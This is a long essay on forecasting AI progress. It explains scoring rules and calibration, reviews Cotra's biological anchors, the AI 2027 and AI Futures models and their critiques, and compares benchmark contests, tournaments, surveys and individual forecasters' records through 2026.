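Counting from 2019, Alexander's rule gives a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. To check that figure later, people would have to agree on what counts as an ending. If METR's time horizon took ten months to double instead of four, some would say the trend had ended and others that it had slowed. Forecasters avoid this argument by starting with a question that has a rule for settling it, such as whether METR will publish a 50% time horizon above 167 hours for any model by 30 June 2027. The rule should also cover what happens if METR changes its tasks again or stops publishing.

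A forecaster asked when something will happen can spread the probability over many years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate a leading company's coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Reporting only the median would leave out the 10% chance he gave of it happening within 18 months.

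### Scores and calibration

Once the answer is known, a scoring rule turns the stated probability into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple one in 1950. If $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is

$$(p - o)^2.$$

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Researchers calculate a language model's loss on a token the same way. Lower is better for both.

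| Stated probability | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Forecasters get their best expected result on both scores by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a Brier score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Reporting 95% instead worsens it to 0.27. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.01% get logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2, while their Brier scores are almost equal.

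A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score, because someone who always states the base rate is calibrated but doesn't distinguish likelier events from less likely ones. Measuring calibration also takes many questions. With ten forecasts of 70%, the share that come true has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and with a hundred it is still nearly five.

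Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Counting resolved questions understates the shortage, because their outcomes are correlated. If AI improves faster than a forecaster expected, twenty of their milestones may all arrive early, and those misses are closer to one mistake than to twenty because they share a cause.

### Biological anchors

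The most influential early attempt to turn trends into a probability distribution over dates was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and is now at METR. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's visual summary of her method, Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Nobody knows what "training a brain" corresponds to, so she used six possible answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

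| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Operations | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | what one brain computes up to the age of 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | a brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | the same brain-sized network, with feedback within 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
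| Neural network, long | the same network, with feedback that can take up to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford these amounts. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

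The current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The article traces the error in Cotra's forecast mostly to one parameter, based on a review by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and a later one by Tom Davidson with data up to 2025. Both were close on spending and prices. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

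In a rough calculation, the assumed growth rate moves the forecast by about a decade. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train in 2020, and the medium anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Growth of 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, reaches the anchor in about 2041. Growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches it in 2031. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 8.3-fold growth and a date of 2032 or 2033. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

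Cotra had written that she spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on the study that found a 16-month halving time in image recognition, then assumed slower progress because a real transformative task might be harder. Later research found that algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Even the study's faster rate, about 68% a year, would have been much too slow.

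The report's structure held up better than its forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model used fixed values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used a wide distribution for that rate, her forecast would have assigned more than 8% probability to the years before 2030, even if she didn't know the right value.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered a less charitable explanation, suspecting that social pressure had fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had used a correct figure for algorithms, the reader thought, she would have adjusted some other number until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little choice about the algorithms figure, because the image-recognition study was the only one of its kind she could have used. The reader answered that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022,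 she listed about five changes, and none was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. So she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by changing other inputs, though this doesn't show that she avoided one on purpose. People could suspect the same of any model with many uncertain inputs, but Cotra published hers, so others can at least check them one by one.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

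By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate METR's time horizons instead of reasoning from comparisons with the human brain. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model started from the 80% time horizon at the time, about 15 minutes. Its other inputs were the horizon's current doubling time, the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, the shape of the growth curve, and how much AI would speed up research before reaching that level. The forecasters gave each uncertain input a probability distribution and ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those distributions.

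In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, mainly of the shape of the model's curve. The model gave 45% weight to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes five months, that curve reaches one working month after 31 months and ten working years after 41. With a constant doubling time, it takes 47 and 81 months. The choice of curve therefore changes the forecast by 16 months at the lower threshold and more than three years at the higher one, and METR has too few data points to settle which is right. Titotal also noticed that with shrinking doubling times, a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would barely delay the result.

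The forecasters paid titotal \$500 for finding mistakes and replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for their own. They argued for their curve on conceptual grounds. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also think that long projects depend mostly on general skills that carry over between projects, such as planning and noticing errors, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. They replied to the point about nanoseconds that an AI with a shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later.

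The first argument is sound if one accepts the definition, but it doesn't show when the curve begins to bend. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own coding experience. He judged how hard each doubling would be at different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He expected the bend to become substantial between weeks and months. By that estimate, the model's curve was too steep at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no better function that was equally simple.

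Titotal had also found a bug in how the model estimated AI's effect on the speed of research. The speedup factor rose from 1.1 at present to 8.5 at the arrival of the superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave a factor of 3.06 where Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

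That is a large change for a model that had attracted so much attention, and titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on work of this kind. Lifland answered that they can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI is implicitly assuming that AI won't upend the profession soon. Lifland is right, but it doesn't follow that a detailed model is better than a rough guess, because it is better only if it predicts something.

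### The AI Futures Model

The project's next model, from December 2025, still extended METR's trend, but it also included slower growth in computing power and staff, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model has three stages. In the first, an "automated coder" takes over a company's coding. In the second, AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by learning to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, a skill the project calls research taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

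With Lifland's median settings in both models, this one put the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the old one did. Two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, one from updated estimates for the time horizon and other parameters, one from slower growth in inputs, and one from including the computing power that experiments need. Most of the change came from revising the model rather than from new observations of AI.

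The forecast's weak point was still the shape of the curve. Changing the one parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Replacing Daniel Kokotajlo's accelerating curve with a plain exponential, while keeping his other settings, delayed the date by five years, to 2034.

Random draws can represent uncertainty about such a parameter, but not about whether the model has the right structure. Forecasters have to use their judgement to account for the latter. Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown mistakes, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added a year. But unknown errors can also make a forecast too late, as Cotra's largest error did.

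Kokotajlo also wrote that he would expect AI sooner if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. Todd calculated that revenue then grew at a rate of eightfold a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people still disagreed about the curve. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

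### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.) In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

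They responded with several simple extrapolations, none of which assumes that automation will speed up progress any further.

| What they extended | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that researchers report from AI, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
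| The research speed-up gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first line is a simplified version of the project's own model and most of the data come from one company. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

They also filtered the full model, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a SAR in those histories was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May made the date later. Filtering is the correct way to learn from a surprise if the model is right, but a result with a probability below 4% under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model in August and gave such an acceleration a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Their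 overall probability would have been $0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 30\%$, or about 9%. After METR's report, their confidence in the model should have dropped to $3.2/9.2$, or 35%.

The project now expects a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on a SAR before 2029. The project also gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which it describes as AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

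This episode counts partly in favour of the method. In August the forecasters gave a probability for something that could happen within months, and in November they published the miss with possible explanations. A forecaster who had only written that AI might soon speed up research would have nothing to correct. But the miss was in the part they had worked on most. In December 2025 they lowered their estimate of AI's effect on research before full automation, for good reasons such as diminishing returns, and METR then reported a much larger effect than their model predicted.

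The evidence on how closely AI progress matched the AI 2027 scenario was unstable. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) judged that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that benchmarks and data centres dominated this figure, and that by the project's own grading the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

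The question the model did so badly on is also still unsettled, because the factor of 1.7 is itself an estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli estimates that AI caused 44% of the acceleration, in which case a doubling would imply a factor of only about 1.4. He also points out that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although DeepMind's own results on automating research looked less dramatic than Anthropic's. That would be surprising if AI's help with research now decided who leads, though DeepMind's rivals may still have stronger unreleased models.

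Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. It is fair to judge any forecaster this way, because someone who can predict which way their forecast will move next month should move it today.

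### Lines against causal models

A causal model can show what would change a trend, which a line on a plot can't, though it isn't obvious that the model forecasts better overall. The model lists the inputs, and someone who knows that chip factories take years to build can work out what happens when orders exceed capacity. Spain's economy grew every year from 1994 to 2008 and was still smaller in 2014 than in 2008. Nothing in the growth figures pointed to a slump, but the country's dependence on construction and foreign borrowing did. When a model's forecast fails, forecasters can also replace the faulty inputs and keep the rest, whereas a failed extrapolation has no separate parts to correct. Once Crox had replaced Cotra's figures, the rest of her reasoning gave a date that still looked plausible in 2026.

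The case for extrapolating the line is that a list of causes is never complete, and it tends to omit discoveries more than obstacles. Obstacles are often visible in advance, because people can count chips, power stations and unused text. The discoveries that will get around them are harder to list, for the reason Popper gave. A forecaster who reasons carefully about causes will therefore tend to predict slowdowns that don't come. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo attributed the recent speed-up in time horizons to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and argued that they couldn't keep scaling it so fast once it made up most of their training compute. He therefore leaned towards expecting growth to fall back to its long-run average, starting about then. The argument was sensible, but METR's next measurements showed the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

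Extending a straight line didn't work well either. METR's original line, which assumed a seven-month doubling time, fell far behind, and only the line fitted to models since 2024 came close. Preferring that line in January 2026 meant believing that reasoning models had started a new trend, which is a claim about causes. The pair of lines that did best in Epoch AI's comparison of curves required a similar judgement about where to divide the data.

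Causal models are harder to test against past data than extrapolated lines. The AI Futures Model has many more adjustable parameters than there are independent observations of AI speeding up its own research, so a good fit to past data is only weak evidence that the model is right. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to stress-test such models and systematically compare their predictions with what happens, and Titotal did some of this work as a hobby.

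For the next year or so, it is hard to forecast more accurately than by extending the recent trend line. Anyone who departs from it should give a specific reason and a date by which its effect will be visible. Over longer periods, the inputs to AI progress are more likely to change, and the line doesn't account for such changes. If companies agreed next spring to cap the computing power used in training, extending the time-horizon plot would still give the same date, while a model with compute as an input would at least give a different one.

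## How AI forecasts have turned out

For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dates that people had published for human-level AI since the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones. They also concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everybody else's, but they had misread their spreadsheet. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later pointed out that their data didn't record whether a predictor was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person had arrived at the date, with "expert authority" as one option. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Their study therefore doesn't show whether experts do better than laypeople.

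Reviews of general technology forecasts are more encouraging, at least for computing. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributed the difference to the steady fall in the cost of computing, which Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate.

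*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when something would happen, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. The predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

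### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

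| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams from school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about \$2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and no such limit, and the MATH result of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

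The 12.7% forecast for MATH missed by a wide margin only because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

Forecasters also had hardly any trend to extend, because MATH was only a few months old and researchers had tried few models on it. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested using other new benchmarks as a reference class. On Lambada, one such benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. Someone who knew a few such cases would have thought a jump much more likely.

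In 2021, Steinhardt was startled that the forecasters expected AI to score 52% on MATH by 2025. By 2025, leading models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of it.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, with his reasons. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although combining two methods that were already published would probably have given 74.2%.

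Steinhardt ranked himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about equal, followed by AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics), and Hypermind. The ranking covers only two benchmarks. The experts and superforecasters had forecast results for 2024, not 2023, so he judged them partly by what Metaculus then expected for 2024. His second review also left out robustness to altered images, the only subject on which the forecasters had been too optimistic the year before.

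### The tournament of 2022

Those experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity in 2022 and tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

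| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500.

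The experts did worse than the superforecasters on the tournament's questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was \$4.50 and the experts' was \$3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts expected 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply be more optimistic about the technology they work on. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

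Individual members of both groups failed to beat either of two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. That is the best direct evidence for extrapolation in these records, but it covers all the subjects together. The simple rules also did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, whereas predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

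### The yearly survey

At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the 421 people who answered. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
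| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
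| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than Steinhardt's had in 2021, partly because they had newer information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and the organisers later updated the reference scores. The forecasters even overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* did too, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the best score at that point was 74.5%.

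The miss on revenue is harder to excuse, because the outdated starting value explains only part of it. The three companies' revenue was already about \$6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives only \$19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

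People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well in the survey as those who expected it sooner, so the results don't show whose long-range dates to believe. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched the next round, which closes for scoring at the end of December.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but a few are already interesting.

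In the survey round that began on 20 April 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours.

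The experts' median forecast implied growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, a doubling about every seven months. This matches METR's original trend, although METR had already published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would have given nearly six hours. METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the forecasts. If the ratio between the two horizons is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is between four and ten hours, above all three medians.

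It may even have passed eight hours, which the median expert expected by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than the experts in 2022, but now they predicted faster progress.

Aigazine reports that experts on the panel had also given a 20% chance that AI would solve, or greatly help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These famous mathematical problems each carry a million-dollar prize, and Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A single result is little evidence of how well calibrated the experts were. But they had given only a 60% chance even for 2040, so many of them evidently expected the problems to remain unsolved for a long time.

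### Greenblatt's update and its reversal

Individual forecasters have smaller records, but their reasons are easier to follow. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed Kwa used, thought progress might become very fast. He could imagine METR's 50% horizon reaching eight hours by the summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its probability that AI could fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. The length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days that year, but the post read the data as fitting a one-time jump with o3 followed by a return to the older pace. It forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

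Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives a horizon of about 12 hours in mid-September 2026, or 18 hours using METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. The actual horizon was about 40 hours. Greenblatt's line would have reached 40 hours between March and July 2027, so AI got there six to ten months early.

He changed his mind sooner than that. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026, he wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations. He gave this little weight at first, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. He now estimated that the doubling time during 2025 was about three and a half months, half the long-run figure.

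His forecast for 2029 is still open, but the short-term assumption behind it, that growth would fall back to near its old rate, has proved wrong. A reader of the August post had asked whether he was reading too much into the release of a single model, and in hindsight he may have been.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark. On 14 January 2026, she published forecasts for the end of the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had reported, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra explained that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by December. She thought recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile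 of about 40.

The forecaster used the trend as a careful forecaster should, starting from the long-run line, adjusting it for a stated reason and giving a range. In an informal poll about the same date, ten METR staff gave, on average, a 29% chance of a time horizon above 32 hours.

Seven weeks later she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally because its confidence interval was so wide. She gave more weight to the long tasks the model had solved, and to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for December was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

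That was a very large revision. In January she had given about a 1% chance to anything above 100 hours, assuming her distribution was roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

So far the January forecast looks better than the revision. GPT-6 Astra's measured 40 hours is right at her original 80th percentile and 1.7 times her original median, while the revision's 100 hours is 2.5 times the measured value. This comparison is provisional because METR changed its tasks, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, which could raise the record before the year ends. Still, judging by the evidence as of December, calling the January forecast "much too conservative" was too strong.

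The straight-line extrapolations did no better as a group, because they differed so much. Extended from Opus 4.5 to 31 December, METR's three doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give time horizons of about 20, 40 and 110 hours. Cotra's January median was close to the slowest extrapolation, and her March guess was close to the fastest. GPT-6 Astra reached the middle extrapolation's December figure of 40 hours about three months early.

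When Cotra made a forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what that trend implied. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, so the trend's prediction was too low by about a third of a year's progress.

### Comparing the methods

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026, published in March 2025, were also too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that readers who took the leaders'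 "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

A factor of up to three is fairly large. Nobody has tested whether it applies to longer predictions, but if it did, something a leader predicts in three years could take nine.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher picture of public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two verdicts are compatible because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. It also selects the most prominent predictions, and predictions that things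 will go on as before rarely become prominent.

The choice of questions can also make forecasters look too pessimistic. People write questions about a benchmark or a competition because AI is still bad at it, and developers then work on it for the same reason. A score that starts at 2% or 7% can hardly fall, so any large change will be an increase. Questions about abilities that many people expected soon, such as reliable household robots or fully driverless cars in every city, might have made forecasters look too optimistic.

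All the scored AI contests described here ran between 2021 and 2026, when progress repeatedly sped up. In such a period, the highest forecasts tend to win, whether they come from insight or temperament. Earlier forecasts may have overestimated progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Farmer and Lafond could test extrapolation on 53 technologies over decades, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

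With those reservations, some forecasting habits have a better record than others. Group forecasts were more accurate than those of most members. People who wrote down numbers and reasons, as Steinhardt and Cotra did, could find out which assumption had failed. The forecasters who did worst on AI mostly expected slower progress than the recent trend, often without explaining why it would slow. No profession's record stands out nearly as clearly.

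AI systems may soon be the best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his judgement of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August a bot led the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but other people's bots were also among the leaders. These results don't show whether AI systems can forecast AI progress in particular, where they face the same shortage of settled questions.

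Nobody has shown that accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy over decades. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the best short-range forecasters had no shared view of the future for others to adopt. Long-range forecasts of AI are also unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, between two rounds of the large survey of AI researchers, held a year apart, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

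The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the superforecasters will do slightly better than the experts if he hasn't (0.01 against 0.09) and much worse if he has (4.6 against 2.4).
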